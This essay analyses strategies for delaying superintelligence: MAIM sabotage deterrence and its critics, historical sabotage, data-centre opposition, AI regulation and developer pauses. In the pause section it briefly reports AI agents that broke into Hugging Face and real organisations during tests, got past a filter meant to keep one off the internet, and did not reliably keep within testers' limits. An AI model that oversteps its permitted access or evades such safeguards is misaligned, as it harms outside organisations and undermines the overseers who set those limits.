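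Hendrycks and his co-authors call MAIM the default regime, meaning that it already describes where the great powers stand, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and too hot to put underground easily. AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. A capable state could therefore disrupt a rival's project today. MIRI asks why, in that case, states do not already go beyond export controls and threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Perhaps governments do not yet expect superintelligence soon. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

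The proposal also includes measures to keep frightened states from starting a war by mistake. Governments would tell each other what they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival would think they were preparing to rush to superintelligence. They would also learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, at first by spying and later through inspections and checks on where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would postpone superintelligence for some years, until states could agree on a more durable arrangement.

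### What deterrence needs

To deter a rival from an action, a state has to convince it that the harm would exceed the benefit. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. The lower steps of the MAIM ladder work by denial, because they damage only the AI project, while the top step works by punishment.

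Either kind requires several conditions to hold at once. Nuclear deterrence meets most of them, but the deterrence of AI projects meets them only partly.

| What deterrence needs | With nuclear weapons | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A red line | Launching a nuclear weapon, which no one does by degrees | Fully automated AI research, which companies approach gradually |
| A way to see someone cross it | Satellites and radar detect missiles within minutes | Satellites can see buildings, but better algorithms leave no outward sign |
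| The ability to act | Submarines can strike back after a surprise attack | States can damage data centres, perhaps without stopping the project |
| The will to act | A country already under attack has little left to lose | The attacker must start a conflict over something that has not happened yet |
| A reason for the rival to comply | A country that does not attack stays safe | A country that stops its project is safe only if its rival stops too |

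Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, made the point in the last row in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project, just as it would if it carried on and was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on would leave the state worse off than giving up, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, leaving less for research, and its defiance would persuade everyone else that it meant to dominate them.

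### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values if its rival built superintelligence first. Sabotage would remove 40% of that danger, since it might fail or only delay the rival. The rival has a 50% chance of retaliating, and the state would lose 300 units if it did, so the expected loss from an attack is 150 units.

If *p* is the chance that the rival will succeed if left alone, an attack averts an expected loss of *p* × 0.4 × 1,000, or 400*p*. The state attacks when 400*p* is greater than 150, that is, when *p* is above 37.5%.

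| What the state believes | *p* | Expected loss averted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is close | 90% | 360 | Attack |
| The rival is far away | 10% | 40 | Wait |
| Cannot tell, and thinks "close" and "far" equally likely | 50% | 200 | Attack |
| Cannot tell, and thinks "far" four times as likely | 26% | 104 | Wait |

In the third row, the state always attacks, even though half the time its rival is nowhere near superintelligence. In the fourth, it never attacks, and one time in five it lets a dangerous project finish. Deterrence fails in both rows because the state's decision doesn't depend on what the rival is actually building, so the rival gains nothing by being harmless.

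Inspection would help both countries. In the third row, the state gains an average of 50 units by attacking without inspecting. If it could inspect first and attack only when the rival was close, it would gain 210 units half the time and nothing otherwise, or 105 on average. A rival with a harmless project would also want inspectors, because they would save it from an attack.

Now suppose the rival has such strong cyber defences that only missiles would work. A missile strike would remove 80% of the danger but cause an expected harm of 700 units, because it could start a war. The state would then attack only if *p* were above 87.5%. It would attack less often, but each attack would be far more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers such a situation dangerously unstable, although it otherwise favours deterrence as a way to prevent a race.

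### Whether anyone could see the danger coming

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks the real world looks too much like the bottom two rows of that table. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American rivals. On the other hand, a country that bought a huge number of chips for an ordinary national cloud service might look as if it were racing.

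A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it. The agencies would also have many projects to watch, since at least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, some at several sites. Governments might spread false information about their progress. Even honest monitoring would be hard to accept, because a spy who can see how far a project has got can probably also steal from it.

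Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side thinks the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is near, so each wants to attack first. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection, also consider the risk of miscalculation in the ambiguous period before AGI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They also think most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and respond. A threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections.

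MIRI considers that last step circular. To demand inspections, a state must threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line, but without inspections it cannot see whether the rival has crossed it. The state could instead threaten to attack something visible, such as data centres in general, but that would mean attacking projects that might be harmless. MIRI's objection is strong as long as the line is fully automated research.

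Developments since 2025 have made that line look less clear. AI took on much more of the companies' research work in 2026, yet people still directed it. MIRI had predicted this kind of smooth progress and warned that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. That example shows that a vague threat can deter a sudden, shocking act, but it is weaker evidence that one can deter an activity that companies already carry out every day and expand a little each month.

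### Whether sabotage would buy much time

An attack on an AI project can destroy chips, but algorithms and partly trained models survive wherever the developer has kept copies. MIRI points out that a developer can restart a disrupted training run from the last good version. Attacking the hardware is also difficult because the chips are in many places under different owners, who could switch them off as soon as they noticed something wrong.

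A rough calculation suggests that a single attack might set a rival back by only months. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and an attacker destroys all of them but leaves the suppliers alone. Over the next year the country would receive 1.5 times as many chips as it had lost. It would end the year with 60% of the stock it had planned, about seven months behind schedule. A year later it would be only about two months behind. The true delay would be longer if the new chips had to wait for new buildings, and the researchers would have lost months of experiments. But holding a rival back for several years would take repeated attacks, or an attack on the chip factories that both sides rely on.

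Defenders of MAIM say it can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A developer that expects attacks has to disperse its computers, bury them or guard them, which takes money and time. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* mentions that an attacker might also claim to have tampered with a model, which would make its owner nervous about using it for military purposes. And if the attacker is only slightly behind, a short delay may be all it wants. China, for instance, would need only about seven months to catch up with the American leaders.

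That would do little to delay advanced AI, however, because Chinese developers would carry on from there. Sabotage can cause a longer delay only if it hits both countries or both decide to hold back.

### Whether it would end in war

The ability to sabotage a rival's AI project is of little use if the rival would respond with missiles. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the MAIM threat is not credible and proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. Leaders in either country would need extraordinary confidence in their intelligence agencies to bomb the other's territory to stop an AI project.

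CNAS discussed the options in an August 2026 report. The report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, thought cyberattacks on a rival's AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but that bombing would carry the greatest risk of escalation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. That headline overstates the report's position, which was to recommend that the US hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene.

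Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, still reacted angrily. Its article *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* compared talk of strikes on civilian infrastructure to terrorism and reminded readers that both countries have nuclear weapons. This matters because deterrence depends on how the other side understands a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a country seeking total power, and expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the stakes. A plan for deterrence by mutual nuclear destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. In 2026, though, China's state press described the sabotage threat as American aggression, which is close to the RAND critics' complaint that MAIM is unilateral and coercive.

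Even the milder forms of sabotage might lead to escalation. Data centres serve hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as AI research, so a state that meant to damage one training run could do far more harm than it intended.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Critics have compared the two and found that MAIM lacks some features of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, note that the victim of a covert cyberattack may not know whom to punish.

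Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this irrelevant because MAIM threatens to interrupt a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Sabotage can deter a state whether or not it knows who was responsible. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Their reply deals with the question of attribution, but it gives up what made the nuclear standoff fairly safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is bigger than

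(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where *I* is the cost of launching the strike, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can reply. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and π is 10% (invented figures again), the prize would have to be worth 9,100. If π rises to 90%, a prize of about 122 is enough. Submarines keep π low, so both sides can afford to wait.

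A race to AGI has no equivalent of the submarines that let a nuclear power strike back after an attack. The paper assumes that the first state to reach AGI dominates the other so completely that the loser cannot strike back, and that if the winner's AI escapes control, both countries are ruined. Waiting is therefore dangerous for the state that is behind. MAIM is meant to solve this by having that state threaten sabotage early, while the leader is still vulnerable. But the state must then act before the leader reaches AGI, a deadline that nuclear powers have never faced.

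### Whether the arrangement could settle down

The LessWrong essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Without a settled pattern of behaviour, each side has to guess what the other will do, and guesses about sabotage can go badly wrong.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does find an equilibrium, but it is a bad one for both countries. In his simplest model, the US and China each choose once whether to sabotage the other. Suppose, for illustration, that both economies grow 3% if neither country sabotages and 2% if both do, and that if only one does, it grows 4% and its victim 1%. Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and grow 2% instead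 of 3%.

Root finds that repeating the game makes this contest more unstable, although repetition often makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other next time. The prospect of sudden AI-designed "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike also makes the contest more unstable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. His model is a simplification, but it suggests that whether the two governments cooperate depends less on the threat of sabotage than on whether both think superintelligence is dangerous to its owner.

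Hendrycks and Khoja would accept some of this. They expect conflict by default, and see inspections and clear warnings as ways to replace unplanned attacks with bargaining. Mutual sabotage would still slow AI development, and the slowdown might last until one side found a way to protect itself.

### What past sabotage achieved

Nuclear programmes provide the best-known precedents, but experts still disagree about how much sabotage delayed them. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the US and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. MIRI estimates that this was about 11% of the centrifuges the worm could have reached. Officials in the Obama administration told the journalist David Sanger that the wider campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who studied inspectors' records,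 concluded in 2013 that the evidence for any serious delay was weak. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is even harder to judge. Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the US-led coalition ten years later. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack. Saddam Hussein then started a secret one, and by 1991 it was approaching success. If she is right, the strike led Iraq to replace a slow project that inspectors could visit with a faster one they knew little about.

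The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 produced the same kind of disagreement within a single government. A leaked early assessment by military intelligence put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon later claimed it was up to two years. Eight months after the strikes, the US and Israel went to war with Iran again.

None of these attacks ended the ambition behind the programme. They may also make sabotage look more effective against AI than it would be, because enriching uranium requires a few specialised plants, and a country that loses one cannot buy a replacement. But frontier AI moves so quickly that a developer delayed by even six months could lose its lead. The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres set the company back by more than that, though Amazon had no urgent reason to rebuild there and a government in a race would.

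### What happens in exercises

Researchers have also had people act out the race in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments, such as the US and China, and the companies that develop AI. Its designers drew their conclusions from 43 games over four years. In the games, the companies usually end up racing each other, and they stress safety to governments but often neglect it in private, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, and the designers say this concern has grown over the years.

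MIRI's analysis describes similar exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other covertly, and both continue developing AI at a slower pace. Its author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles stopped development. In one session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team began by blocking all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

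These games show that well-informed people find sabotage a natural choice when they are told that superintelligence is near. They are much weaker evidence of how often real governments would choose it, because players can start a war without anyone dying and the rules largely determine how much damage an attack does.

### How deterrence could change the date

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the US would back down. He multiplies these to get about 25%, which he presents as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by six months or more.

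By Delaney's own definitions, the chance of a six-month delay should be higher than 25%. His second step already includes such a delay, and the chance of the first two steps both happening is 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that the US also gives way, which could bring a much longer delay. The estimate also assumes that the US gets close to superintelligence. Multiplying the probabilities treats the steps as independent, but as Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the US to fight back.

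The longest delays would come if both governments decided that a race was too risky and stopped their companies from crossing the line that would provoke sabotage. How long the delay lasted would depend on where that line was. A ban on fully automated research would not delay anything short of that. MIRI wants to fix MAIM by drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see both activities, and a state could interrupt them well before anyone was near superintelligence. But this would start the delay years sooner and hold up useful AI as well as dangerous AI, which gives governments a reason to refuse.

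In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative to threats of sabotage. The US would make itself more resilient to whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop, without trying to slow AI progress. If governments prefer that approach, deterrence will have little effect on when advanced AI arrives.

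Fear of sabotage could also make advanced AI arrive sooner. Delaney points out that a US government that expected attacks might decide not to race visibly, and Arnold expects both sides to hide their progress. A state that expects a rival to notice its project within a few months has a strong reason to skip safety tests and finish quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, which would cut off the supply of chips.

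Secrecy has its own drawbacks, though. A hidden project cannot sell its products to the public or raise tens of billions of dollars from shareholders, and its researchers cannot discuss their problems with colleagues elsewhere. It also needs as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to get ahead of its rival would probably find it easier to leave the data centres where they are, put air defences around them, and let the companies move faster.

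## Public opposition, regulation and deliberate pauses

Countries can slow their own AI development as well as a rival's. Residents can block a data centre in their town, legislators can restrict what developers build or release, and developers can stop work if a model worries them. The resulting delays in 2026 mostly lasted weeks or months, and each affected only one site, state or company.

### Opposition to data centres

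A data center developer usually needs zoning approval from a town or county, environmental permits from the state and a connection to the electricity grid. Opponents can try to block any of these. Most opponents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and pollution rather than to AI itself, so a developer that supplies its own power and pays its own costs may win some of them over.

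Estimates of how much data center development local opposition has stopped vary widely. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest, at least $260 billion of American projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, includes delays as well as cancellations in *Q1 2026* (2026). WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives the project's earlier figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a much lower count by Relae.

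| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, in WIRED | May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in WIRED | Second quarter of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 17 | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | Third quarter of 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
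| Heatmap News | Third quarter of 2026 | Cancelled | – | About $130 billion |

The last two rows cover the same three months, but one total is twice the other. Heatmap News thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Part of the rise since 2024 comes from the building boom, as more proposals give more people something to oppose. In Relae's count, local governments formally refused seven projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

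A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the delay. Heatmap News cites an expectation that the largest technology companies will spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year. If every cancelled project would otherwise have gone ahead in 2026, opponents have removed about a quarter of a possible $1,060 billion. If they removed a quarter of new capacity every year and nobody built a substitute, the stock of AI chips would end up a quarter smaller than planned. For a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, that is a delay of about four months. The delay would stay the same length because the remaining projects would keep growing at the old rate, and it would get longer only if opponents blocked a rising share. If they blocked half, the delay would be about nine months.

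The real delay is probably much shorter, because developers can build elsewhere, though the published totals do not show how many did. A cancellation also matters less when something other than land is scarce, because another project can buy the cancelled one's transformers. The analysts Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the American AI data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly for lack of electrical equipment and power (reported in Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*).

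### State moratoria and the Texas pause

A state can stop many projects at once. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suspended state environmental permits for large new data centres for a year. According to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), the order covers sites using 50 megawatts or more and ends when the state finishes writing new environmental standards. Maine's legislature passed a similar freeze in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, expects New York's order to push investment into other states.

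Texas matters more because far more developers want to build there. On 3 August its governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, postponed the study that would have determined how much power the first group of applicants could have.

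It would be a mistake to count those 474 gigawatts as blocked. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chair of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Texas now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests, which suggests that some developers had requested power for the same project in several places.

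On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The state agency that issues them resumed normal work eight weeks later, on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its audit. The agency then gave SpaceX an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections has lasted longer. In early December ERCOT still planned to finish its audit on the 10th and present it to regulators on the 17th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). By then the pause will have lasted more than four months.

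Developers had ways around both pauses. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the grid order might not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area, or to data centres that generate all their own power. Chevron is building a gas plant for Microsoft that will not use the grid. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found the state still clearing some construction permits during the permit freeze, after which the agency shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

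The pause also had little effect on sites already under construction. Kern cites Epoch AI's estimate that the last two of eight buildings at Abilene, one of OpenAI's largest sites, came online around 1 November, when both pauses were in force. A long moratorium would therefore hurt frontier developers only once they used up the sites they had already secured.

Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Greg Abbott in the November election for governor of Texas, takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules. The regular session runs until the end of May, so a pause of four or five months is plausible, and a longer one is possible if legislators cannot agree.

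### After the November elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided on local data centre measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and finds that voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers give slightly different totals but agree that the only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. About three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported complete bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

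Many of the measures are milder than a ban. Some apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, some last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. But a town that sets a 25-megawatt limit has in effect excluded frontier training, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators draws at least five times as much power.

Opposition to data centres extends beyond people who live near a proposed site. An ABC News poll cited in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News, found 66% of Americans against building more data centres nationally and 72% against building them in their own community. An NBC exit poll reported in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* found that 76% of voters opposed data centres locally and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or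 major factor in their choice for Congress. The 56% figure is weaker evidence of opposition because it combines two subjects and includes anyone who voted in favour of them. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor whose university polled Ohio on the subject, cautioned against reading the results too simply.

Investors noticed the political risk, which The Korea Times lists among the causes of the November sell-off.

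Two weeks after the election, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They are unlikely to get one before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump also strongly supports data centres and has said that communities that reject them will end up "backwards and poor". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

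A narrower fight over public land looks more likely. The administration wants to allow data centres there, partly to get around state and local opposition. ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that a government study found an area of federal land nearly the size of Montana that might be suitable. Several Democrats have proposed bans. If Congress cannot pass one, developers facing local opposition could move to federal land, though they would still need power and water there.

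Technology companies would rather pay more for electricity than face delays. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, has proposed a law that would make data-centre campuses of 100 megawatts or more cover the full extra cost of supplying them with electricity. This would address the complaint that data centres raise household bills, and it would add little to the cost of a frontier data centre, where chips cost far more than power. If it satisfied enough voters, opposition might fade before causing a serious delay.

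### Which laws could stop a model

The main AI laws in Europe and US states do not require developers to get permission before training a frontier model, though most require documents and reports.

| Law | In force | What it requires | Whether it can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, developers must normally test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes, the European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market |
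| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar plans, with incident reports within 72 hours | No, but the state can seek fines |

The European Commission can restrict the sale and use of AI in the EU, but the AI Act exempts research and development before release. A developer could therefore finish its training run and launch the model elsewhere while it argued with the Commission. In an early example of a local restriction, Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country in 2023 over privacy. OpenAI kept serving other countries, and it restored the service in Italy about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

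The EU has meanwhile delayed some of its AI rules. Under amendments that took effect in July, duties for high-risk uses of AI start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from that month. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they affect adoption more than the training of new models.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that in July she announced a new state office, whose first jobs include giving developers a way to report critical safety incidents. Her moratorium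 on data centres is a stricter limit than the state has placed on AI models.

State laws could also lose their force. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has more power than the president to override them, but in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation. The new Democratic majorities seem unlikely to revive the ban while the president opposes stronger federal rules.

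The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already force a company to delete an AI model. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models that the company had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the agency is investigating the leading laboratories. An order to delete a frontier model would set its owner back by months, but an administration that wants faster AI development has little reason to seek one.

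Copyright law threatens training more directly, because developers copy enormous amounts of other people's writing. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. It had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement equals about eight days of the company's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

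Other judges have been less favourable to developers. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the same month but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing work. If higher courts agreed, developers would have to buy licences or remove the material and retrain. Large companies could afford the licences, so the likely result is higher costs and fewer small competitors. A court order to stop using existing models would delay development longer, but publishers have more to gain from payment. Claims by people harmed by chatbots mostly concern product design, and companies can usually respond by adding safeguards or limiting who may use their products.

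### Developers that paused

The pauses of 2026 followed alarming behaviour by the companies' own systems. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic found that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced restrictions on outside hacking tests and on its riskier training environments.

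OpenAI began another pause on about 25 September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, by the Press Trust of India (2026), quotes the company's promise to stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep within the limits its testers had set.

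| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning before release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, probably for less than eight weeks |
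| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | From November to January, if it keeps to its plan |

The eight-week figure is inferred from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI could hardly have released a new model for office work while its best models could not use tools.

A company that stopped all its work for two months would lose about half a doubling in time horizon at the recent pace, but none of these pauses was that broad. A developer that delays a training run can use the chips to run experiments or serve customers, and its engineers can prepare the next run. The two companies also mostly stopped different things at different times, so one could advance while the other waited. The pauses probably delayed the frontier by weeks. They matter mainly as evidence that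 leading developers will give up some speed when their own models frighten them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports, and said it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, it delayed its next training run anyway. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and the pressure to do so grows if a rival releases something better.

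### Calls for a shared slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would buy "an extra year or two". His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside AI companies, the industry would then coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate across borders. ANI reports that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

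Delaying advanced AI by a year or two would require much more than the pauses so far. If a capability is three years away at the present pace, a one-year delay means working at 75% of that pace throughout, and a two-year delay means working at 60%. Outside evaluators could find reasons to slow down, but evaluation alone would not slow development. An agreement between companies to slow down would, but American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies would probably need the government's approval.

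Other leaders disagreed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump was blunter, vowing never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, published on 29 September, the day he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

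The accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train or release models. A serious finding by the auditor might cause a delay, but the company would decide whether to act on it.

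Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't restrict development, and Trump said soon afterwards that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

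### Whether slowing alone gives away the lead

The main objection to any slowdown is that other developers will not join in. A company that stops can lose customers and researchers to a rival. If the US stops, Chinese developers, who have trailed by about seven months on average, could take the lead within a year. Advanced AI would then arrive only a few months later than it otherwise would have, and from a developer that cared less about the danger. This reasoning underlies Anthropic's new policy on pauses and much of the opposition to American regulation.

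This objection is strongest against a long pause by one developer. A short pause would shrink the leader's advantage less than it seems, because rivals cannot distil a model that the leader withholds, and a Chinese developer that caught up during the pause would have far fewer chips with which to move ahead. The US could probably pause for several months without losing its lead, but American companies are much closer to one another in capability and would need to pause together.

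For longer pauses, supporters of a slowdown rely on verification. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it. Governments could agree to build it even if they disagreed about whether to use it. If they later decided to halt frontier development, each could check that the others had stopped. MIRI expects that a halt might have to last decades, but still prefers it to deterrence by sabotage.

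Inspectors verifying a halt would concentrate on chips. This would work well at first, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators is hard to hide. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer could get the same result three years later with about 3,700 of today's chips, which would be much easier to hide. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, or governments would have to restrict research on algorithms too. A halt on its own would slow research on algorithms but not stop it. Verification therefore looks good enough for a slowdown of a few years but much less reliable for one lasting decades.

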